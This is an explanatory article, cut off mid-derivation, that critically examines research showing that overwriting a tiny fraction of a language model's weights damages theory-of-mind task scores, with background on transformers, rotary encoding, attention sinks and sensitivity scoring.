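# How small changes to a few weights can damage what a language model can do, and what this shows about how the model works

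## Weights, attention and the measurement of sensitivity

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model usually has billions of them. Most weights matter very little individually, and overwriting a few thousand chosen at random leaves the model writing and answering questions much as before. But overwriting certain small sets of weights lowers the model's score on one kind of task, or stops it from writing coherent text at all. For example, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* that changing about 0.001% of a model's weights lowered its score on theory-of-mind tasks, which require working out what another person believes.

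Such results raise two questions that are easy to confuse. One is how fragile a capability is, meaning how little damage it takes to lose it. The other is whether the model computes that capability in the sensitive weights. An experiment can show that a capability is fragile without showing where the model computes it. Knowing what the weights do and how researchers decide which ones are sensitive helps explain why.

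### What the weights do

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard layer as an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. Both parts add their result to the hidden state rather than replace it, so a layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

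The weights are the entries of the matrices in the attention and feed-forward parts. Attention uses four matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. The feed-forward part of most recent models uses three, called gate, up and down. Each matrix turns one vector into another by taking weighted sums, so a single weight sets how strongly one entry of the input vector counts towards one entry of the output vector. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has about 16.8 million weights, and 0.001% of them is about 168 weights.

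After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Training lowers the average loss over a very large amount of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among four tokens. Wu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.14 on Wikipedia text for the undamaged Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Adding 0.5 to its average loss would raise its perplexity to about 10.1. Adding 0.005 would raise it to 6.17, a change no reader would notice.

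### Queries, keys and rotary position encoding

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. In every head each token gets a query, a key and a value, three vectors of perhaps 128 entries. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token; later tokens are off limits. It divides these scores by the square root of the vector length and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The head then adds up the values, each in proportion to its share. In symbols,

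attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each query.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If the leading score drops to 2, the shares become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, even though the other two scores are unchanged. Each score comes from the dot product of a query and a key, which equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. A head's attention to a token can therefore fall either because one of these vectors shrinks or because the angle between them widens.

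Apart from the block on later tokens, nothing in this calculation depends on word order. Many recent models supply the order with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. The head splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats every pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle that grows with the position of the token:

θ(p, m) = p · b^(−2m/d)

Here p is the position, m is the index of the pair, counting from 0, and b is a constant that the developers choose. Wu and colleagues give b as 50,000. With that value and d = 128, pair 0 turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and completes a circle roughly every six tokens. Pair 48 turns by 50,000^(−0.75), or about 0.0003 radians, per token and needs about 21,000 tokens for a circle. The higher a pair's index, the more slowly it turns, so the low-index pairs are the high-frequency ones.

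Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it affects the dot product of a query and a key only through the angle between them. A query at position 90 and a key at position 80 undergo different rotations, but the resulting change in the angle depends only on the gap of ten positions. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, sets out the algebra and highlights pairs that rotate so slowly that they never complete a circle within the longest text the model accepts. In Phi-1, a small Microsoft model with 16 rotary pairs per head and a limit of 2,048 tokens, these are pairs 11 to 15. Such a pair barely distinguishes neighbouring positions, but it can keep a key at a nearly constant angle to the queries over a long stretch of text.

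### The attention sink

That steadiness contributes to an odd pattern in trained models. In many heads, most of the attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionately large share of attention although its content matters little; *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term in this sense. The first token is often a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which the software puts in front of every text.

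The marker is not essential to a sink. Sinks are commonly accompanied by massive activations, which are unusually large entries in the hidden state. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary developed massive activations when tested in first position. The first token has no earlier token to draw on, so the attention part treats it the same way whatever text follows.

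Softmax partly explains why sinks exist. Attention shares must add up to one, so attention has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Gu and colleagues found that the first token can take this attention with little effect on the output. In Llama 3 8B, its value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so even a large share of it adds little. Its key is also short, but it attracts attention because the angle between it and the queries of later tokens is small. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters with a form of attention whose shares need not add up to one, no sinks appeared. Jonasson traced the angle to a slow rotary pair in one head of Phi-1. In pair 12, only two of more than 800 tokens had keys that gave a positive dot product with the average query, and those two were the sinks.

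Massive activations and attention sinks usually appear together, but one can change without the other. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), adding a gate to attention halved the largest hidden values but changed the share of attention on the first token by no more than the normal variation between training runs. Evidence about one therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

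### Few weights, or small changes

A perturbation is a change researchers make to weights or internal values to see how it affects the model's behaviour. An ablation is a perturbation that removes a component by setting it to zero or to an average value. A mask lists which weights to change.

A "tiny perturbation" can mean changing few weights or changing each weight by a small amount. Random noise and ordinary fine-tuning typically change all the weights slightly, whereas most experiments on fragile weights change very few weights by a lot. Wu and colleagues, for example, replace each chosen weight with the average of the unchosen weights in the same matrix. Positive and negative weights largely cancel in that average, so the replacement nearly sets the weight to zero. If the weight was large, this is a large change to it, even if only one weight in a hundred thousand is replaced.

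This matters because the usual methods for finding sensitive weights come from a theory of small steps.

### Sensitivity scores

The direct way to find the weights that matter would be to delete each one in turn, measure the loss and put the weight back. With eight billion weights that is out of the question. A sensitivity score is a cheaper estimate of how much the loss would change if a given weight changed. The common scores all come from the Taylor expansion of the loss. If weight i changes by δᵢ, the loss changes by about

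ΔL ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (the last sum over i ≠ j)

plus terms of third order and higher. The gradient gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i. Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along that weight, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away from a level spot. The cross terms Hᵢⱼ record how the effect of changing one weight depends on a change in another. Together these second derivatives form a square matrix, the Hessian.

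The simplest score is the size of the gradient g, which ranks weights by the effect of an equal, very small change to each. Deleting a weight of value w changes it by δ = −w, so the slope term becomes −wg. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, prove that wg equals the gradient with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size. It therefore measures sensitivity to a relative change, such as one per cent of the weight's current value.

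At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero and neither of these scores has anything to work with. The classic answer dates from 1989, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set out to shrink a network for reading handwritten digits by deleting the weights that mattered least. They made three simplifying assumptions. Training has reached a minimum, so the gradient term vanishes. The costs of several deletions simply add up, so the cross terms vanish. The loss is nearly quadratic, so the higher terms vanish too. What remains for each weight is its saliency:

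s = ½ H w²

Two example weights show the effect of the factor w². Weight A has curvature 100 and value 0.01, and weight B has curvature 4 and value 0.5. The table gives the rise in loss for three kinds of change, calculated using the quadratic approximation.

| Change | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Move by 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Move by 10% of its value | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Remove | 0.005 | 0.5 |

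Weight A ranks first by curvature alone, and a fixed nudge of 0.01 does raise the loss more at A than at B. But removing B raises the loss a hundred times as much as removing A. If a model starts at a perplexity of 6.14, removing A takes it to 6.17 and removing B takes it to 10.1. A score that works for small nudges can therefore pick the wrong weights to delete. Ranking by size alone is no safer. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced the related method Optimal Brain Surgeon, warns that small weights can be necessary for low error.

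Curvature is also expensive to compute exactly. Many studies, that of Wu and colleagues among them, substitute the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. They run the model on n examples, take the gradient for each example separately, square it and average the squares:

F̂ᵢᵢ = (1/n) Σ gᵢ(x)²

The gradients are squared before they are averaged because gradients from different examples can otherwise cancel, leaving an average slope of zero. Under some conditions, the average of the squares approaches the true curvature. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that those conditions rarely hold in practice and that the empirical Fisher does not in general capture second-order information.

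*On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) gives the example of estimating the mean of a set of numbers by minimizing half the average squared distance to them. In one dimension, the curvature of this loss is 1, whatever the numbers are. The average squared gradient at the minimum equals their variance, which might be 100 for scattered numbers and 0.01 for tightly clustered ones. More data does not remove this difference between the curvature and the average squared gradient. A high empirical Fisher value shows that individual examples produce large gradients at a weight, but it is weaker evidence that the loss curves steeply there.

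The assumption that the model sits at a minimum is also doubtful. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates that the loss of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters has large negative curvature on Wikipedia text, so the loss still falls in some directions. The estimate covers one model and short sequences, and the paper calls it only indicative. In addition, a score for one capability uses the loss on a small collection of, for example, stories or sums. Training minimized the loss on much broader data, and a minimum of that loss need not be a minimum of the loss used for the score.

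Le Cun and colleagues compared their predictions with measured losses. In a network with 2,578 free parameters, the two agreed until about 800 parameters, some 30%, had been deleted. After that, the real loss rose faster than predicted. They attributed this partly to the cross terms, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and partly to the higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted. They deleted the weights with the smallest predicted effect first. Experiments on fragile weights start with the largest predicted effects, where deleting even one weight may be too large a step for the approximation. Scores can therefore help researchers choose which weights to test, but they have to change those weights to find out what they do.

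### Random steps and the worst step

The usual control in these experiments is a random mask of the same size, which typically has almost no effect. Geometry shows how much of this contrast to expect even if the chosen weights have no special function, so the contrast is weaker evidence for such a function than it may seem.

For every Hessian there is a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the cross terms disappear. The curvature along each of them is an eigenvalue. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, give the standard result for a short step of length r away from a minimum:

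- worst possible step: ΔL ≈ ½ r² × largest eigenvalue
- random step, on average: ΔL ≈ ½ r² × mean eigenvalue

In a space of D dimensions, a random step has, on average, only 1/D of its squared length along any particular eigenvector. If one of a million directions has an eigenvalue of 1,000 and the rest have 0.001, the mean eigenvalue is about 0.002, so the worst step raises the loss about 500,000 times as much as a random step of the same length. With a step length of r = 0.1, the random step raises the loss by 0.00001 and the worst step raises it by 5.

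The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) describes a persistent pattern in trained networks, where most eigenvalues of the Hessian are near zero and a few are isolated outliers.

The same reasoning also applies to individual weights. The diagonal entries of a matrix have the same mean as its eigenvalues, so a weight picked at random has, on average, only the mean curvature. Similarly, if 80,000 of eight billion weights are sensitive, a random mask of 80,000 weights will include an average of 0.8 of them.

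Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. At a noise scale of 0.0015, its scores in mathematics and general knowledge were unchanged at 0.84 and 0.76, and its coding score slipped from 0.88 to 0.86. With more noise, the coding score fell to 0.74 at a scale of 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005, and zero from 0.006 on. Chen and colleagues then used optimization to search for the direction of weight change that would do the most damage. When they moved the weights along it by the same distances, the model lost every capability they tested at the smallest step.

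The score stayed flat and then dropped sharply when they marked each answer right or wrong, but it declined smoothly when they used a measure based on the probabilities the model assigned. A random perturbation can therefore change a model considerably without changing its test score, as long as it doesn't change which answers are right. A study that reports both a task score and perplexity is comparing two measures that respond differently to damage.

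A random control shows that the chosen weights matter more than most weights. But any method that reliably picks weights of high curvature would give the same result, whether the scores came from stories about false beliefs, chess problems or recipes, so the control doesn't establish what the weights are for.

### What selective damage requires

Selective damage is a loss on one capability that is clearly larger than the loss on comparable others. Comparable capabilities are hard to find. Chen and colleagues observed that easier tasks tend to tolerate more noise. Scores stay flat over a wider range of noise on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, than on GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. General damage will therefore lower the score on the harder task first and look selective, so the comparison tasks need to be as hard for the model as the target task.

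Matching tasks by starting score is reasonable, but it may not be enough. Qwen2.5-7B started with a higher score in coding than in mathematics or general knowledge, yet its coding ability tolerated less noise. A stricter match would use tasks whose scores fall by similar amounts under the same random noise.

A mask built from stories about beliefs may consist largely of weights that the model needs for any demanding question. To find out, researchers have to repeat the procedure with other material, such as arithmetic or questions about where the objects in a story are, build a mask of the same size from each, and test every mask on every task. If the belief mask lowers scores by 15 points on belief questions and 14 on arithmetic, and the arithmetic mask does much the same, the procedure has found weights of general importance. If each mask lowers scores by 15 points on its own task and two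 on the other, the damage is selective.

Wu and colleagues partly address this by excluding weights that also score high on ordinary web text. But a weight that isn't needed to predict an average web page can still be needed to answer questions of every kind, and they built no masks from other tasks.

Even a clean result in both directions would not fully establish where the model works out beliefs. The deleted weights might have a more general function, such as tracking the order of sentences, that belief questions depend on more than arithmetic does. Deleting them would then hurt performance on belief questions most, even if the model works out the beliefs elsewhere.

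## The experiment on theory-of-mind tasks

Wu and colleagues posted their study in April 2025, and the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published it on 28 August, according to *Mind Readers* (2025), a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work. They looked for sensitive weights in fourteen open-weight models that use rotary position encoding and have one to eight billion parameters. In thirteen of them, replacing at most 0.005% of the weights lowered the average score on theory-of-mind stories by 6 to 23 points. It is hard to say how much of this drop reflects damage to reasoning about beliefs, and the answer depends on details of the test and the search.

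### The stories

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) adapted two kinds of false-belief task from research on children. Wu and colleagues wrote their own stories following the same pattern to find the weights, and used Kosinski's stories to measure the damage.

In one story, James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out to exercise. While he is away, his wife Linda moves the keys to a key cabinet. James then comes back for his keys. The model has to complete two sentences about the story. "The keys will be taken out of the" should end with "key cabinet", where the keys are. "James will look for the keys in the" should end with "drawer", where James still thinks they are. Psychologists call this an unexpected transfer task.

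The other kind, the unexpected contents task, involves a misleading label. In Kosinski's example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", reads the label and does not look inside. Sam should therefore expect the bag to contain chocolate.

A model could answer such questions correctly by always assuming that the character is wrong, or by repeating the label. Kosinski therefore gave each story three true-belief controls, which change the story as little as possible while making the character's belief correct. In the controls for the car-keys story, James watches Linda move the keys, Linda phones to tell him where they are, or Linda finds the keys but leaves them in the drawer. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, a cousin explains what is in it, or the label is correct. Every story also has a reversed version, with the two locations or the two foods swapped.

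Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model answered all 16 prompts correctly, two for each of the eight versions. GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved 60% of the tasks without the true-belief controls and 20% with them. Even so, in a published reply to Kosinski, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for further tests to rule out simpler explanations such as associative learning.

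Wu and colleagues scored the stories more leniently. They averaged the percentage of correct answers across eight kinds of story, two with false beliefs and six with true ones. A model that always named the real location or contents, whatever the character believed, would get every false-belief story wrong and every true-belief story right, for an average of 75%. The best undamaged model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B, averages 66.88%. A model's average can therefore change considerably without any change in how well it tracks what a character knows.

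### The search for sensitive weights

For each story, Wu and colleagues computed the loss only on the final token, the answer word. They used the gradients of this loss to calculate every weight's empirical Fisher score. They then listed the highest-scoring weights in each matrix, up to a fraction κ of that matrix's weights.

Many of those weights presumably matter for any text. To exclude them, Wu and colleagues computed the same scores on C4, a large collection of web pages, this time with the loss on every token. They again listed the top fraction κ of each matrix and removed these weights from the list made from the stories. The remaining weights formed the mask, and Wu and colleagues replaced each one with the average of its matrix.

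They repeated this for 25 values of κ, from 0.0002% to 0.005%, and tested the damaged model each time. For each model, they published the result from the κ that lowered its theory-of-mind score the most.

For Llama 3 8B, κ was 0.003%. A query matrix in this model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights, so the list has about 503 entries. The attention and feed-forward matrices across all 32 layers hold about 6.98 billion weights, so the limit for the whole model is about 209,000. The true number is lower because some weights were struck off the list. The study's abstract gives 0.001% as the order of magnitude. The reported κ is higher than 0.001% in ten of the fourteen models, but for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B it is only 0.0002%, or at most about 14,000 weights.

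Removing the C4 weights from the mask only partly filters out the weights that matter for web text. At κ = 0.003%, it removes only the 503 weights in a query matrix that matter most for such text. A weight in the mask that ranks 504th of 16.8 million on web text stays there and counts as specific to theory of mind.

The two lists also differ in more than their subject, because one comes from single answer words at the end of a short story and the other from every token of ordinary web pages. Weights that help a model finish a question with a word from earlier in the text would score higher on the stories than on C4, whatever the stories were about. The stories used in the search also included true-belief controls, so some of the gradients came from cases where the right answer is the object's actual location.

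The method also ignores the cross terms of the Hessian. Wu and colleagues checked this by sampling 100 weights from each matrix of Llama 3 8B and estimating the second derivatives among them. The diagonal entries were orders of magnitude larger than the rest. But a mask of 500 weights has 500 diagonal terms and 249,500 cross terms. If all the cross terms pushed the loss in the same direction, their total would match that of the diagonal terms even if each were 499 times smaller. The cross terms probably cancel in part, but a random sample can't show how much, because the weights in the mask are far from a random sample.

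### The scores before and after

The table gives the results for all fourteen models. The average and the perplexity are the published figures. The other two columns are means of the published scores for the two false-belief stories and the six true-belief stories, rounded to one decimal place.

| Model | κ | Average | False belief | True belief | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0030% | 61.69 → 49.00 | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
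| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.0002% | 60.81 → 51.69 | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0004% | 60.56 → 50.94 | 57.3 → 53.0 | 61.7 → 50.3 | 6.25 → 6.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.0016% | 64.88 → 47.88 | 72.5 → 35.0 | 62.3 → 52.2 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0044% | 51.69 → 39.62 | 19.5 → 13.8 | 62.4 → 48.3 | 9.77 → 10.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.0050% | 56.63 → 40.19 | 17.3 → 12.3 | 69.8 → 49.5 | 13.18 → 14.79 |
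| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0002% | 50.63 → 42.94 | 45.0 → 36.5 | 52.5 → 45.1 | 7.82 → 7.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.0012% | 60.38 → 51.06 | 42.5 → 37.3 | 66.3 → 55.7 | 11.06 → 11.44 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0030% | 64.69 → 47.81 | 38.8 → 38.8 | 73.3 → 50.8 | 7.14 → 7.70 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.0034% | 58.88 → 43.81 | 33.3 → 29.8 | 67.4 → 48.5 | 7.60 → 8.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0040% | 66.88 → 43.44 | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
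| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0026% | 38.25 → 38.13 | 14.5 → 33.8 | 46.2 → 39.6 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.0008% | 55.00 → 48.75 | 26.8 → 17.8 | 64.4 → 59.1 | 13.15 → 14.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.0026% | 50.38 → 42.63 | 21.3 → 18.3 | 60.1 → 50.8 | 25.06 → 28.30 |

Wu and colleagues chose κ by the damage it did on the same stories whose scores they report, so the reported losses are somewhat inflated. The lowest of 25 independent readings is on average about two standard deviations below the mean. If scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the lowest would therefore show a "loss" of about 4 points even without any real damage. The inflation is smaller here because masks for neighbouring values of κ share most of their weights. Choosing κ on half of the tasks and reporting scores on the other half would have removed the problem.

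Chance does not plausibly explain drops of 10 or 20 points. When Wu and colleagues replaced randomly chosen weights over the same range of κ, the theory-of-mind score and perplexity barely changed. The same search found no damaging mask in Jamba, a model without rotary encoding. In a December 2025 seminar talk, *Sparsity and Scaling*, Wu reported "zero degradation" for the random control.

A random mask of the same size also differs from the chosen one in its arrangement, because the chosen weights are clustered. For the query matrices of Llama 3 8B, the published figures imply that the mask occupies on average roughly 40 rows or columns, whereas 503 weights scattered at random would touch about 470 of each. Weights in the same row all contribute to the same entry of the query, and weights in the same column are all multiplied by the same entry of the hidden state. Replacing a dozen weights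 in one row may therefore have a much larger effect than replacing one weight in each of a dozen rows. A better control would keep the clustered pattern but move it to other rows and columns. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the damage comes from the particular weights and how much from concentrating the changes in a few places.

### False beliefs and true beliefs

If the chosen weights help represent beliefs that differ from reality, damaging them should mainly lower scores on the false-belief stories. This happened in Llama 3 8B, whose false-belief scores fell by 31 points on average, while its true-belief scores fell by fewer than 7. On the popcorn type of story, its accuracy fell from 66% to 32% when the character had only read the label, but rose from 42% to 50% when the character had looked inside.

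Most of the models don't follow this pattern. In nine of the fourteen, true-belief scores fell further than false-belief scores, and the mean losses across all fourteen were 12.7 points on true-belief stories and 8.7 on false-belief ones. Qwen2-7B lost 22.5 points on true-belief stories and nothing on false-belief ones. Some of the smaller models initially got fewer than one in four false-belief stories right, so their scores couldn't fall far, but that doesn't explain the results for Qwen2-7B, which started near 39%, or Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 57% and lost only 4 points.

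In two models, overwriting the "theory-of-mind" weights raised the false-belief score. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score rose from 87.5% to 96.0% on the false-belief version of the unexpected contents task. But it fell from 41% to 17% when the character had looked inside the container, and from 89.5% to 66.5% when someone had told the character what was in it. The model seems to have repeated the container's label more often, which is one of the shortcuts Kosinski designed the controls to catch.

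Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score hardly changed, falling from 38.25 to 38.13 even at the most damaging of the 25 values of κ. But on the contents task, its false-belief score rose from 18.5% to 54.5%, while its score for characters who had been told the truth fell from 77% to 40%.

These shifts look more like changed answering habits than a lost ability. We can roughly separate the two by adding the scores for two stories that differ in what the character has seen. Suppose a model ignores whether Sam looked inside the bag. If it names the label in 60% of cases and the real contents in 40%, it scores 60% on the false-belief story and 40% on the story where Sam looks. The two scores can't total more than 100%, whatever the model's habit, because it gives the same mix of answers to both stories. A total above 100% means that the model responds to whether Sam looked.

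Nine of the fourteen undamaged models pass on this measure, including Llama 3 8B with a total of 108 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 142.5. After the damage, only Llama 3 8B Instruct still exceeds 100, with 113. This is the best evidence in the published scores that the damage affects how models use information about what a character has seen, not just their habits. It isn't conclusive, because a damaged model might also more often name neither food, which would also lower the total.

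The equivalent comparison for stories like the car-keys one gives a different result. For every undamaged model, the false-belief score and the score for a character who watches the move add up to 100 or less. The total is exactly 100 for Qwen2.5-7B and 71.5 for Llama 3 8B. A model that sometimes answered with neither location could take account of what the character saw and still total 100 or less. But the scores give little sign that the models did this, so they had little of this ability to damage.

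### Ordinary text, exam questions and copying

Wu and colleagues wanted masks that harm theory of mind but leave language intact, so they also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. In some models it changed little. Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 10 points on the stories while its perplexity rose by 3%, from 6.25 to 6.44. Llama 3.2 3B lost nearly 8 points while its perplexity rose by 0.5%, and the perplexity of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell slightly. These models had the smallest masks, and their results are the strongest evidence that a capability can be fragile while text prediction stays intact.

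The largest losses on false-belief stories came with much more general damage. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B each lost 30 points or more on those stories, and they also had the largest relative rises in perplexity, at 21%, 16% and 19%. The change raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text to 7.46, most of the way to the 7.82 of the undamaged Llama 3.2 3B, a model less than half its size. Llama 3 8B still writes fluently, but it has become worse at predicting text of every kind, and its accuracy may well drop first on questions that require following a story.

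The damage also lowered scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, in most of its 57 subjects. Scores fell more in logical fallacies and moral scenarios, while those in global facts and high school mathematics fell little or even rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that the weights have more to do with short-term than with long-term memory, and that the subjects with larger losses are closer to theory of mind. In the talk, Wu gave business ethics as an example of a subject that requires reasoning about human behaviour.

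That reading is possible, but it rests on a few subjects picked out after the results were known. Spotting a logical fallacy means finding the error in an argument, which doesn't require knowing what anyone believes. MMLU questions also have four options, so a model could score about 25% by guessing. If it already scores close to that in a subject, it can hardly get worse, and a small loss there is weak evidence of what the damage spared. A proper test would sort all 57 subjects by how much they involve other people's thoughts before looking at the losses, and compare subjects with similar starting scores.

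Wu and colleagues also tested copying, and they rely mostly on this result to argue that the damage disrupts a model's ability to track position. They gave the models passages of 2 to 100 tokens from Wikipedia and asked them to repeat each one exactly. After the damage, most models did worse, especially on longer passages, and their results varied more from run to run. Wu and colleagues call the ability to locate information within a text "contextual localization".

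Their score is the share of input tokens that occur anywhere in the output:

S = (number of input tokens found in the output) / (number of input tokens)

Word order doesn't affect the score. If the input is "the dog chased the cat" and each word counts as one token, the output "cat dog the chased" gets a full score, because all five input tokens occur in it, with its single "the" counting for both. A perfect copy followed by a page of nonsense also gets a full score. The damaged models lost points because words were missing from their output, which could happen if they stopped early, got stuck in a loop or drifted into other text. Their copying did get worse, but the score gives no direct evidence that they confused positions. Comparing the two texts token by token, or counting the insertions, deletions and swaps needed to turn one into the other, would provide that evidence.

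### Masks from other tasks

Wu and colleagues had no masks from other tasks to compare with theirs. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, but with units instead of weights. A unit here is one entry of the hidden state that a layer passes on.

To find units for theory of mind, the researchers used ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. In a false-photograph story, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed, so the story has the structure of a false-belief task but doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. They picked the units that responded more strongly to the false-belief stories than to the false-photograph stories. They found units for mathematics the same way, by comparing hard sums with easy ones. They then set the top 1% of units to zero in eleven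 language models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested the models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks.

On all three benchmarks, removing the units found with arithmetic lowered theory-of-mind scores more than removing the units found with false-belief stories. Removing the false-belief units did not lower scores significantly more than removing units picked at random, or even the units that responded least.

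This doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, because Jamaa and colleagues selected units by activity rather than by gradients, and removed a share of units hundreds of times as large as the share of weights in any of Wu's masks. Their chosen units also failed the comparison with a random control, which Wu's weights passed easily. Still, it is risky to label Wu's weights by the task used to find them. If removing units found with sums can hurt performance on belief stories more than removing units found with belief stories, the material used in a search is a poor guide to what the selected parts do.

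False-photograph stories would make a good comparison for Wu's method because they are about as long as the belief stories, have the same two candidate answers and end in the same kind of answer word. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found attention heads that help produce false-belief answers and are also used for photograph stories and even Python code, so a mask built from photograph stories might well overlap heavily with one built from belief stories. As of December 2026, no other team seems to have repeated Wu's experiment.

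### How the researchers interpret it

The journal version has a new title, *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. A news report on it, Petrova's *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* (2025), describes the same procedure as the April version, including the subtraction of general-language weights, the 0.001% share and the random control. According to Petrova, the researchers acknowledge that they studied mainly particular types of false-belief task and that irony and social blunders remain untested. They also accept that an apparently sophisticated social skill may arise from more basic mechanisms for language structure and context. This explanation fits the losses in copying, MMLU and perplexity better than the idea that some weights are reserved for social reasoning.

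The university's press release goes further, describing a small, specialized set of connections that handles social reasoning. In it, Zhaozhuo Xu, one of the researchers, hopes for more efficient models that switch on only the parameters that handle a given task. The experiment doesn't bear on whether this would work, because Wu and colleagues showed only that the model did worse when they damaged a few weights. They didn't show that those weights could do anything without the other seven billion.

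In the talk, Wu warned that compressing a model could accidentally wipe out its "social circuits". Two common ways to compress a model are pruning and quantization. Pruning deletes weights, and methods that follow Le Cun and colleagues delete the least sensitive first, so they would tend to spare weights like those in this experiment, provided that the text used for scoring brings out their importance. Quantization stores every weight with fewer digits, which changes each one slightly, whereas Wu and colleagues overwrote the chosen weights completely. A model can need a weight and still work when that weight is rounded. Testing whether compression harms theory of mind in particular would require compressing the models and comparing how much their performance drops on belief stories and on other questions of similar difficulty.

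## The proposed link to position encoding and attention geometry

Wu and colleagues also tried to explain why overwriting so few weights does so much damage. In models with rotary encoding, the largest entries of the queries and keys fall in one or a few rotary pairs, which they call the dominant frequency. According to them, the sensitive weights are concentrated among those that produce these large entries. Overwriting these weights turns the first token's key away from the queries of later tokens, so the first token gets less attention and the attention sink shifts. Attention that used to go to the sink then goes to the wrong tokens, and the model reads its context less well, including stories about beliefs.

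The comparison with random masks establishes that overwriting these weights made the scores fall. The evidence for the proposed steps between the overwriting and the fall in scores is correlational. Wu and colleagues measured angles and sinks in damaged models but never changed either one on its own, so the rotated key, the shifted sink and the lower scores could be separate effects of the same damage.

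### Where the sensitive weights sit

Each row of a query or key matrix produces one entry of the query or key, so a sensitive weight's row shows which rotary pair it feeds. In layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, the largest entries, averaged over heads, lie around pairs 39 and 40 of 64, and the query matrix's sensitive weights cluster there too. For other layers and models, Wu and colleagues compared the dominant pair with the three pairs that contained the most sensitive weights, and plotted the closest of the three. That choice makes the match look stronger, because if the three pairs were scattered at random, at least one would fall within three places of the dominant pair about 30% of the time, compared with 11% for a single pair.

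The cluster in layer 2 is still unlikely to be an accident, but the search method would tend to produce it whatever the stories were about. A query affects the model only through its dot products with keys. If we ignore the rotation, which only mixes the two entries of a pair, the slope of a score s along the weight in row r and column c of the query matrix is

∂s/∂W(r,c) = k(r) · x(c) / √d

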